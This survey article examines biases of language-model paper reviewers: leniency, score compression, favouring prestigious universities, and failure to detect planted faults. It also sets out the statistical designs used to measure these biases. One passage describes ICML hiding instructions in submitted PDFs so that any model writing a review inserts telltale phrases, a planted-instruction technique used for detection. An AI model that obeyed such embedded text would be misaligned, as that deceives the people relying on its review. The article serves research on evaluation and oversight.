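# Biases of Language-Model Reviewers Toward Fluent, Prestigious or Machine-Written Research Papers

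## What is a language-model reviewer, and when does a preference count as bias?

In peer review, journals and conferences ask specialists to judge a research paper before deciding whether to publish it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of that work. A language-model reviewer is a model that receives a manuscript and returns a review, a score or an accept/reject decision. Most of the evidence about such reviewers comes from machine learning, a field that publishes mainly at conferences, and especially from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), NeurIPS and the AAAI conference. Each receives tens of thousands of papers a year. Researchers usually study reviewers' scores at ICLR because it also keeps its reviews public, even for papers it rejects.

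### From manuscript to score

A reviewer receives the manuscript and instructions explaining what the venue values and what each rating means, then writes an assessment and picks a rating. ICLR's form in 2024 and 2025 asked for separate marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, plus an overall rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where a 6 meant the reviewer leaned toward acceptance and a 5 toward rejection. Three or four people review each paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. No particular average rating guarantees acceptance. Roughly a quarter of submissions are accepted (27.4% at ICLR in 2026).

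A model reviewer gets its instructions in a prompt. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 ICLR submissions with the conference's guidelines and criteria, and had each model fill in the review form field by field, each field building on the earlier ones. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) generated almost 400,000 model reviews to test detection software, and found that both the content and the recommendation shifted substantially with the prompt. They therefore told each model which verdict to reach, and the model wrote a review to match. Because the prompt has this much effect, a result about "GPT-5 as a reviewer" is a result about GPT-5 under one set of instructions.

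In a fully generated review, a model produces both the text and the score, with no human judgment. In an assisted review, a person uses a model to explain background, tidy prose or expand notes, and the score may be entirely that person's own. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, stress that reviews collected from real conferences reflect people using models, and that these people may accept, change or ignore the model's suggestions. Detection software cannot determine how a reviewer used the model, because it examines only the words. A reviewer who reads a paper closely, decides on a score of 3 and has ChatGPT write up the notes may produce text that looks fully machine-written, while another may ask the model for a verdict and retype it.

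Reviews also differ in what the reviewer knows about the authors. In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors don't know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows. All four conferences use double-blind review. A model that receives an anonymous manuscript has no university name to react to, though it can still react to the prose. Many journals use single-blind review, and a model given a public preprint usually sees the authors' names too.

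### Bias, leniency and compression

Reviewer bias is a systematic change in a reviewer's score caused by something that does not bear on the merit being scored. If the same manuscript receives an average score of 6 with no affiliation listed and 7 with a famous university on the first page, the extra point is bias.

Under that definition, whether a preference counts as bias depends on the merit being scored. AAAI lists clarity of exposition among its review criteria, along with significance, novelty and soundness, so a model should raise its presentation score when an author improves the prose. It is biased if it also raises the soundness score when the proofs and experiments haven't changed. An overall rating combines presentation and soundness, so how much it can legitimately rise depends on how much weight the venue gives to writing.

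Favoring a paper because it comes from a leading laboratory is bias in the sense used here, even if such papers are better on average and an uncertain reviewer would guess more accurately by considering the affiliation. The venue asked for a judgment of this manuscript, and the affiliation adds nothing to the manuscript. A reviewer who relied on it would rate a strong paper from an unknown college lower because of the average quality of papers from similar colleges.

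Two other faults are often mistaken for bias. Leniency means giving higher scores than human reviewers do, whoever wrote the paper, as when human reviewers average 4 on a set of papers and the model averages 7. Rating compression means giving nearly the same score to papers of very different quality. For example, human reviewers give two papers a 3 and an 8, and the model gives them a 6 and a 7. Fichtl and colleagues' 50 submissions show that one fault can occur without the other.

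| Reviewer | Mean score | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Gap | Correlation with mean human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | – |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 scored the papers two and a half points higher than human reviewers did, but ranked them in roughly the same order. Llama and Qwen gave even higher scores, which barely helped predict which papers the conference accepted. The sample is small and all three models date from 2025, so the exact figures will not apply to current systems.

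If one lenient model scored every paper, its leniency would do little harm, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. Leniency becomes a problem when the model reviews only some of the papers. If one of a paper's four reviews is generated and 2.5 points too generous, it raises the paper's average by about 0.6 points, which is about 40% of the 1.5-point gap between accepted and rejected papers in human reviewers' scores.

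Comparing average scores is not enough to identify any of these faults. Suppose a model scores papers from ten rich universities one point above the rest. It may be responding to the names, or those universities may have more computing power and produce better experiments. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, found that ICLR submissions with more machine-written text received lower scores. One explanation he offers is that their authors put less thought into the research.

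Even when a model is compared with human reviewers, it can appear to favor one group of papers only because its scores span a narrower range than theirs. Suppose a model gives every paper a 6, while human reviewers give weak papers a 3 and strong ones a 7. In a group where 80% of papers are weak, the human average is 3.8, so the model scores 2.2 points higher. In a group where 20% are weak, the human average is 6.2, so the model scores 0.2 points lower. The model appears to favor the first group by 2.4 points, although it gives every paper the same score. Sharma and colleagues trace much of the apparent leniency of assisted reviews toward machine-assisted papers to a milder version of this effect, in which assisted reviews are lenient toward weak papers in general.

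### How much reviewing models already do

Emi works for Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text. He ran the software on the ICLR 2026 reviews and labeled 15,899 of them, or 21%, fully AI-generated; more than half showed some AI involvement. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) use the same labels in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* and put the total number of reviews at 75,800, covering 19,490 papers.

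The 21% is probably a sound count of reviews whose text came largely from a model, but a less certain count of reviews whose score did. Yu and colleagues found that most of 18 open-source detectors struggled to catch generated reviews without also flagging human-written ones. Pangram's product was not among the 18, and in Emi's own check on reviews from 2022 it never labeled a human review fully generated. NeurIPS cites internal and external audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean fewer than 80 wrongly labeled reviews at ICLR. Distinguishing a generated review from a heavily edited one is much less reliable. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews in which the detectors often labeled human reviews polished by a model as machine-written.

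In 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a model and warned that using one to generate a review from scratch could breach its code of ethics. Its later, stricter *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. That would let organizers compare the person's judgment with the finished review.

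AAAI has gone furthest in making model reviews official. For its 2026 conference, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues generated one clearly labeled AI review for each of 22,977 papers, in under a day and for less than a dollar per paper (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. Survey respondents rated them above human reviews on six of nine criteria, including the detection of technical errors, but only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. AAAI is continuing the pilot for 2027, again without ratings, and will show reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own.

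ICML 2026 let its community choose between two policies on using language models in peer review. The conservative policy banned their use. The permissive policy, described in ICML's *LLM Policy*, let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to list strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some of the reviewers who would accept either policy to one of the two. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

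This is weaker evidence than it appears that using models doesn't affect scores. Pangram's classifier labeled 48.2% of the sampled reviews human-written in the group that was not supposed to use models, and 35.4% in the other group, so the policy changed how about one review in eight was written. If model use raised the score in each of those reviews by half a point, the two groups' average scores would differ by about 0.06, which is inside the interval. The trial is much more informative about the choice between the two policies than about how a generated review affects a score.

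Bans are also hard to enforce. ICML hid instructions in its PDFs that would make a model insert telltale phrases into any review it wrote. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers after catching 398 of their designated reviewers using a model. The hidden instructions exposed around 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, but in Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model.

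An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 comes closer to measuring how models influence reviews. It randomly assigned each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no model, open-ended access to a model, or access with structured guidance. NeurIPS logs every exchange with the model, and the area chairs who rate the reviews do not know which condition produced them. In September 2026, Kim and colleagues described the experiment as still in progress, and no results appear to have come out by early December.

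In May 2026 Fichtl and colleagues surveyed 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals. About half of the conferences allowed reviewers some use of models, while a fifth of the conferences and 58% of the journals prohibited it. Only AAAI and one imaging journal ran their own AI-assisted reviewing. Model scores thus reach publication decisions mostly through reviewers who use models without saying so. Systems that automate research use the scores more openly. In these systems, Biswas and colleagues note, software now writes papers, critiques them and revises them in response.

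### The human baseline and the missing yardstick

Human reviewers are a poor standard of comparison, though they are the usual one. In 2021 the NeurIPS organizers sent a sample of submissions to two independent committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. With about a quarter of submissions accepted, that figure would have been about three quarters if the committees had chosen at random. They agreed more than chance would predict, but many papers were still accepted because of which reviewers they were assigned. Trials that hid authors' names have shown that people also respond to status, and King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list bias due to author characteristics among the known failings of human review. They find that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure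 they could construct. This result leaves the question of bias open, because a better review can still come with a score that depends on who wrote the paper.

Models are noisy as well. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study in which GPT-6-Sol, the steadiest model tested, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. Averaging several reviews reduces this noise but not any bias the reviews share, and model reviewers seem to share a lot of it. Baumann and colleagues found that scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores.

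Those two numbers could also mean that the models agree because they detect quality that people miss. Ruling that out would require a true measure of each paper's quality, which nobody has, so every study uses a stand-in that affects the result. Baumann and colleagues used the conference's decisions. On 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. But this comparison may favor the human scores, because area chairs base their decisions partly on them and ICLR had told the chairs which reviews two detectors flagged as entirely AI-generated.

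Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper and treated its rating as the paper's quality. This avoids the circularity, but the rating is as noisy as any single reviewer's. Biswas and colleagues planted flaws in published papers to test whether their system could find errors. The damaged version is worse by construction, which is the closest anyone has come to a known answer. But this method works only for flaws that somebody thought to plant, and it cannot show whether the intact paper deserved a 5 or an 8.

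## How can an experiment separate bias from a real difference in quality?

A researcher can test for bias without knowing what score a paper deserves, because two versions of a manuscript that report the same research deserve the same score. The researcher changes one feature of the paper, such as the university named on the first page, and checks whether the model's score changes. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, because the second version's score shows what the paper would have received if that one feature had been different.

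### Scoring the same paper twice

The experimenter chooses papers, preferably at random from the full range of submissions, because a model may treat weak and strong papers differently. They make a second version of each paper, changing one feature and keeping everything else the same, including the file format. The model scores the two versions with the same prompt and settings, but in separate sessions so that it can't compare them. Because scores vary from run to run, the experimenter has the model score each version several times and averages the results.

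Write Eᵢ for the average score of the edited version of paper i, and Oᵢ for the average score of the original. The difference for that paper, and the estimated effect across n papers, are:

dᵢ = Eᵢ − Oᵢ

effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

If s is the standard deviation of the differences, the standard error of the effect is s / √n, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. Subtracting within each paper removes the effect of the paper's quality, which raises or lowers both scores together.

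A difference in score between two versions of a paper is caused by the feature under test if nothing else that could influence the score differs. The rest of the text must therefore match, and so must the model, which a provider may update between batches of reviews. Statistics cannot show whether the effect is also a bias, because that depends on the merit being scored.

Suppose an experimenter edits 60 papers, and the edited versions score 0.45 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in the score changes. The standard error is 1.2 / √60, or 0.155, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.75. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

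The scores might have risen even without the edit if the experimenter picked papers that had scored badly the first time. Some of those low scores were bad luck and would tend to rise on a second scoring. To measure this, the experimenter rescores a control group of 60 other low-scoring papers without editing them. Their scores rise by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The estimated effect of the edit is then 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. The control group's average rise has a standard error of 0.129, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.155² + 0.129²), or about 0.20. The interval now runs from −0.05 to 0.75 and no longer rules out zero. A control group of 600 papers would narrow it to about 0.04 to 0.66.

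For a fixed number of reviews, scoring more papers gives a more precise estimate than scoring each paper more times, although only repeated runs measure the model's noise. Suppose, in the same example, that each version was scored once and that repeated scores of one manuscript have a standard deviation of 0.7. Noise then accounts for 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 of the total variance of 1.44 in the differences, and the other 0.46 comes from real variation in how papers respond to the edit. Scoring each version five times, which takes 600 reviews, cuts the noise variance to about 0.20 and the standard error to 0.105. Using the same 600 reviews to score 300 papers, with one run per version, cuts the standard error to 0.069.

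### Hard and soft ratings

When a language model rates a paper, it assigns a probability to each possible score. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to define two kinds of rating. The hard rating is the score the model outputs when it always takes the most probable option. The soft rating is the average of all possible scores, weighted by probability. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 6 and 0.4 to a score of 5, its hard rating is 6 and its soft rating is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6.

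Hard ratings, which record only the model's most probable score, can hide an effect that soft ratings, which average the scores weighted by probability, detect. Suppose a model gives a paper a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and adding a famous university to the first page changes those probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The hard rating stays at 6, while the soft rating rises from 5.6 to 5.9. If the model draws its answer at random from these probabilities, as chatbots usually do, the paper's chance of getting a 6 rises from 60% to 90%. Hard ratings can also exaggerate an effect. When the probability of a 6 rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the hard rating jumps from 5 to 6, but the soft rating rises by only 0.02.

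Soft ratings exaggerate in a different way when researchers count which version wins instead of measuring by how much. Nearly any edit changes the probabilities slightly, so ties almost disappear. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared the same papers with different university affiliations. For one small model, 94% of the comparisons on accepted papers tied on hard ratings, but only 5% tied on soft ones. They had rounded soft ratings to two decimal places, so a win could be as small as 0.01. They interpret the gap as a sign that training has masked a bias without removing it. That may be right, but any model that has to answer in whole numbers would show some gap, whatever its training.

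A soft rating can also miss some of the variation in a model's reviews. In this study the model wrote out strengths and weaknesses before its rating, so the soft rating reflects only the uncertainty that remained after it had written that text. On another run the model might have written a harsher review and given a 4. Averaging the scores from many complete runs captures variation in both the review text and the rating that follows it. It also works for models whose providers do not reveal the full probabilities. The study reports only hard ratings for the two commercial models it tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and GPT-4o Mini.

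### What else can move the score

An edit that looks simple often changes more than one thing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues altered only the author line of each paper, but they matched the author's name to the university's country, pairing Liam Smith with MIT and Tatenda Moyo with Midlands State University in Zimbabwe. A difference in score could therefore reflect the university's rank, its country or the author's name. Rewriting the prose is even riskier, because a model asked to polish a paper may clear up an ambiguous description of the method, drop a caveat or add a claim, and any of these could justify a different score. Researchers usually guard against this by having people compare the two versions and judge whether the research is still the same.

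Scores from language-model reviewers are noisier than most headline results suggest. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) used language models to score 984 submissions to the reviewing system for the main computational-linguistics conferences. They ran four of their models three times on each paper, and for 40.5% of papers at least one run gave a different score. When they rescored unedited papers, 27% of them scored higher and 28% scored lower. If a quarter of papers score higher after an edit, researchers therefore need a control group of unedited papers to tell how many would have scored higher anyway.

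Averages over many papers are much steadier. In the same study, a model's average distance from the human scores varied by about 0.02 points from run to run but by up to 0.25 from prompt to prompt, and no prompt was consistently best. Using one prompt for both versions of a paper keeps the prompt's wording from creating a false difference, but the result may not hold for other prompts. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their models to be extremely selective and critical, and neutral instructions might produce a different effect.

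The model may also have seen the papers, or even their reviews, during training. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 for this reason when they generated reviews of 2025 conference papers. Memory can distort a paired comparison in either direction. A model that remembers a paper's acceptance might give both versions the same high score, concealing a bias, while one that remembers the real authors might treat a substituted name as a mistake. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) prevented this by using papers that appeared after the training cutoff of every model they tested.

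### Placebo edits and planted faults

Two further controls check the reviewer itself. A placebo edit changes the text in a way that should not affect the score, such as switching from American to British spelling. If the score moves anyway, the experimenter subtracts that shift from the effect of the real edit. A planted fault damages the research, so a competent reviewer should lower the paper's score.

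A study of bias should include papers with planted faults, because a reviewer that ignores the manuscript will pass any test of fairness. Llama 4 Scout gave accepted and rejected papers the same average score, 8.0, so it might well give an 8 both to a paper from MIT and to one from an unknown college. That would not be evidence of fairness. Planted faults also provide a scale for judging the size of a bias. If a famous name raises the score by 0.3 points and an unsupported conclusion lowers it by 0.1, the name affects the score more than the fault does.

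*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) combined both controls in one design. It used 133 papers accepted at major AI and language-processing conferences. GPT-4o-mini mapped how each paper's results supported its conclusions and how those conclusions supported its main findings, then broke one of those links. Some edits turned a correlation into a cause or dropped a condition from a finding. Others added a conclusion that no experiment backed, such as an "even greater improvement of 7%" after a reported gain of 5%. A third kind weakened a result so that it no longer supported the paper's conclusion. This produced 391 faulty versions. Another 540 versions had placebo edits: British or American spelling, active or passive voice, small language errors, or a changed layout.

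Three researchers checked a sample of 92 faulty versions. They judged that 90% damaged the paper's soundness and that 79% changed no more than necessary. Their agreement on the first question was low, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the 90% is uncertain.

Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the originals and the edited versions. They included general models with a simple prompt, a system of cooperating agents, and models trained on real reviews. For each reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych measured the change in the score, in the share of positive statements and in the number of comments about soundness. They then compared the change after a planted fault with the change after a placebo:

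effect of faults = (average change after a fault) − (average change after a placebo)

None of the 12 reviewers reacted significantly more to the faults than to the placebos on any of the three measures. To show that the test could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted fault and lowered its score. It reacted significantly on all three measures. Averaged across them, its response to faults was 1.70 times the standard deviation of the placebo changes. The highest figure for a real reviewer was 0.13, and GPT-4.1's was 0.08.

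The study also shows the danger of running many tests at once. With 12 reviewers and three measures there were 36 tests, so about two would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no reviewer reacted to anything. Two were, with p-values of 0.011 and 0.035. Dycke and Gurevych applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises each p-value according to its rank and the number of tests. The two p-values rose to 0.068 and 0.153, so neither result was still significant. Reporting only those two results, without the correction, would have led to the opposite conclusion.

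The non-significant result rules out a strong response to faults but not a faint one, since by a rough calculation a sample this size would usually detect a difference of about 0.2 placebo standard deviations. Reviews also changed a surprising amount after the harmless placebo edits. Reviews of a paper before and after such an edit shared between 27% and 57% of their points, depending on the reviewer, even though several of the models were set to minimize randomness. Without the placebo group, much of that change could have been mistaken for a response to the faults.

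### Does the right part of the score fall?

In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) damaged one aspect of a paper at a time, using 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024, and checked whether the score for that aspect dropped. GPT-4o exaggerated a paper's novelty, removed key details of its method, or added typos and disorganized text, and then reviewed the result. Removing method details should lower the soundness score, and adding typos should lower the presentation score.

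| Damage to the paper | Change in contribution score (1–4) | Change in soundness score (1–4) | Change in presentation score (1–4) | Change in overall score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated novelty | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Missing methods | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Typos and disorder | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

For each change, Li and colleagues used a directional test to check whether scores fell more often and further than they rose, and an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any change larger than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was one point for the overall score and half a point for the others. The equivalence test matters because failing to find a difference doesn't show that any difference is small. A one-point margin is generous, because the 0.45-point rise in the invented example above would count as equivalent to no change,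 but the shifts in the table are so small that the margin makes little difference here.

The only significant drop was in the presentation score of papers with missing methods. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats a flaw in the science as a flaw in the writing. But the average drop rounds to zero, so a firmer conclusion is that the missing methods hardly affected GPT-4o's scores.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as area chair, reading the paper, its human reviews and the authors' reply. In this role, it gave damaged papers higher scores. Under a prompt based on ICLR's template, the overall score rose by 0.47 points for exaggerated novelty, 0.48 for missing methods and 0.47 for typos. Such different kinds of damage are unlikely to produce almost the same increase independently, which suggests a shared cause. GPT-4o had written all the edits, and Li and colleagues suggest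 that it may favor its own text. A placebo group, in which GPT-4o reworded passages without harming them, could have tested that explanation, but all nine kinds of edit in the study did some harm.

### Newer models find more faults

Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer models notice much more. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors, at three levels of severity, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The best single model, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 with a single prompt caught 59.8% of them, and the best full reviewing system caught 71.6%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best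 model caught 71.

The faults in Dycke and Gurevych's test papers remain hard to find. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a retest on 115 of these papers in which the best reviewer, built on a small model, listed 27% of the faults as weaknesses. A system using a model about 50 times larger listed 21%. The gap between these figures and the ones above must be due partly to the choice of models and partly to the kinds of fault, since a wrong number is easier to spot than a conclusion that goes slightly beyond its evidence.

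The instructions a model receives also affect how many errors it finds. *FLAWS (2025)* describes an early test on 13 papers in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review the paper, but did better when asked to look for errors. In Zubeldia and colleagues' experiment, the coding agent Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61% with detailed instructions. It wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers when given the longer prompt, but just read the paper and replied when given the short one.

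Detection rates are imperfect evidence. A reviewer that complains about everything will find every planted fault, and in Litvak's test the systems that made more comments generally caught more errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but Zubeldia and colleagues had each system review clean copies too, and for most systems fewer than 10% of the complaints about those copies were clearly false. Some planted faults are also too minor to mention. When two people inspected 35 of the faults that Biswas and colleagues had generated, they agreed that 22 were real errors a review should raise and that 9 were too minor. A perfect reviewer that ignored the minor ones would have scored between 63% and 74%.

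Language-model reviewers may be worst at detecting omissions. All the systems missed the same seven of Litvak's planted errors, and in all seven he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper he removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that removing details of the method barely changed GPT-4o's scores.

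These newer tests count how often reviewers mention planted faults, but none shows how far a fault lowers the rating. This is their main gap for the study of bias, because a model can list a serious error among the weaknesses and still give the paper a 6. It remains unclear whether the reviewers that now find most faults also lower their scores for them. Graded faults like Zubeldia and colleagues' would suit a test of this well, because a sound reviewer's score should fall further as the error gets worse.

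### Comparing real papers instead

Counterfactual experiments buy their control at the cost of realism, since they test a model under a chosen prompt on text that someone has altered. The alternative is to analyze scores that real papers received from real reviewers. Sharma and colleagues did this with more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. Using the ICLR part of the data, they asked whether reviews written with a model's help are especially kind to papers written with a model's help. Their regression takes this form:

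rating = β₀ + β₁ × (assisted paper) + β₂ × (assisted review) + β₃ × (both) + research area + error

Each term in brackets is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The last coefficient, β₃, is the extra kindness, estimated at 0.376 points with a 95% interval from 0.221 to 0.532. Reading this as a causal effect requires assuming that, among papers in the same area and with the same assistance status, whether a reviewer used a model is unrelated to the score the paper would have received anyway. If assisted papers are weaker on average, the general leniency of assisted reviews toward weak papers, described earlier, breaks that assumption.

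To remove differences between papers, Sharma and colleagues compared model-assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received both. Assisted reviews scored 0.340 points higher than unassisted ones if the paper was itself assisted, and 0.244 points higher if it was not. The extra advantage for assisted papers therefore fell to 0.096 points (p = 0.058). This comparison is close to a counterfactual pair, except that the paper stays fixed and the reviewer changes. However, the reviewers were not assigned at random, and those who use a model may be busier, less expert or more generous to begin with. Random assignment, as in the NeurIPS 2026 experiment, would address this problem while keeping real papers.

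A regression on real papers would not separate bias from quality for features of the paper itself, such as its authors' university or its prose. Each real paper exists in one version, so the regression has to compare different papers and adjust for their quality, usually using other reviewers' ratings. Those ratings are too noisy. Hatzel and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.18 between human reviewers of the same ICLR paper. Suppose papers from famous universities really are one point better than the rest, and reviewers have no bias. If each rating is the paper's true quality plus independent noise, adjusting for one other rating removes about 0.18 of that point, and the remaining 0.82 looks like bias. Adjusting for the average of four ratings still leaves about 0.53.

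## Do famous institutions and established authors get higher scores for the same paper?

Affiliation bias means scoring the same paper higher when it carries the name of a highly ranked institution. It is fairly easy to test for, because the experimenter has to change only the author line. At least five groups have done this with research papers. Three report a bias and two report none, but in all five experiments papers did slightly better on average under a famous name than under an obscure one.

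### How much a university's name adds

Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, with 12 from each of 21 subfields, half accepted and half rejected. Nine models reviewed each paper with its author listed at each of 16 universities, once as a man and once as a woman. Eight of the universities are near the top of international rankings, including MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua. The other eight are much lower, including Savannah State University in the US, the University of Rostock in Germany and the University of Lagos. Each group therefore had 16 combinations of author and university, and comparing every combination in one group with every combination in the other gave 256 comparisons per paper.

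All nine models favored the stronger universities, but by very different amounts. When Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite reviewed accepted papers, the stronger university got the higher score in 25.2% of comparisons and the weaker one in 7.4%. The rest were ties. For GPT-4o Mini, the figures were 15.3% and 6.2%, and for Llama 3.1 70B, they were only 1.7% and 1.1%.

Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, favored stronger universities when it rated accepted papers. On hard ratings, which are whole-number scores, the stronger university won 4.3% of comparisons and the weaker one won 1.5%. Soft ratings, which average all possible scores weighted by their probability, break nearly every tie, so those shares rose to 68.6% and 26.6%. Leaving out ties, the stronger university won 74% of the hard comparisons and 72% of the soft ones. The soft ratings therefore show about the same lean as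 the hard ones, but in many more comparisons, where the effect was too small to change a whole-number score.

Hard ratings give a rough idea of the size of the gap, which win rates alone don't show. A win in hard ratings means a difference of at least one full point, and most of the examples in the paper differ by exactly one. If every win were by one point, a stronger university would add 0.18 points out of ten for Gemini on accepted papers, 0.09 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.03 for Ministral. A small effect can also be statistically significant. For Llama 3.1 70B, stronger universities won on 90.5% of the papers that didn't tie, with a p-value of 0.0002, but the confidence interval implies that only about 21 of the 252 papers didn't tie.

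*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier audits for not varying prestige and country independently, and in this experiment the author's name also changed with the country. But the gap remained within the three countries that had universities in both groups, with the same author names for both, so rank clearly mattered even if country also had an effect. With Gemini, MIT won 26% of its comparisons and Savannah State 6%. The Technical University of Munich won 26% and Rostock 11%, while Peking University won 26% and Henan University 8%.

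Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, measured the size of the effect by asking four models to referee 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals, for one of the field's top five journals. The models used a six-point scale from "definite reject" to "accept as is". Each paper appeared in 27 versions: one anonymous, six with a university and 20 with an author's name. The table gives the change in score compared with the anonymous version.

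| Name on the paper | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| London School of Economics | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Nanyang Technological University | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
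| Leading male economists | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Leading female economists | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Random male names | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random female names | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

The university figures have margins of error of roughly 0.05 to 0.1, so many of the smaller ones could be due to chance. The larger ones matter on this scale, because Harvard's name alone added 0.24 points, while GPT-4o mini rated papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th only about 0.30 points below papers from the top 25.

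Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, found a smaller effect. They had GPT-4o-mini play both an editor and a specialist reviewer for ten articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. They paired two famous universities with lesser-known ones in the same state, Harvard with Bridgewater State University and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. They tested each article 50 times with every combination of 40 invented authors, the four universities and five prompts. With anonymous controls, this produced 402,500 responses. Papers attributed to the lesser-known universities received quality scores 1.0% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer. On a paper that would otherwise get 85 out of 100, a 1% drop is less than one point.

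This result is less general than the number of responses suggests, because the study gave GPT-4o-mini the same ten papers thousands of times. The responses show very precisely how the model treats those ten, but give little evidence about how it would treat others. Even within the set, the editor's penalty ranged from 0.5% in the physical sciences to 1.7% in the social sciences, with only three or four papers in each field.

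### Why two studies found no bias

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, tested five open models on 200 papers about organ transplants. The models predicted which quartile of the field's journals each paper had appeared in. They judged every paper three times, once with no affiliation listed, once with the US National Institutes of Health and once with the Walter Reed Army Institute. No model's predictions differed significantly between the three conditions, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the models were free of affiliation bias.

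The test was not well suited to finding a prestige bias. Walter Reed came last in the study's ranking, but it is a well-known medical research institute, so the contrast with the NIH was weak. The statistical test also treated the three versions of each paper as unrelated papers, which loses most of the advantage of comparing counterfactual versions of the same paper. The models also did the task poorly, picking the right quartile for 25% to 35% of papers, where guessing would give 25%.

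Together, the five models put 53.6% of papers in the top two quartiles under the NIH, the more prestigious institution, and 51.5% under Walter Reed. Each model's share was higher under the NIH. A two-point difference could easily be chance, but a small bias would also produce a difference of about that size. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 judged 30 abstracts under 30 affiliations, and acceptance rates differed by 1.7 points.

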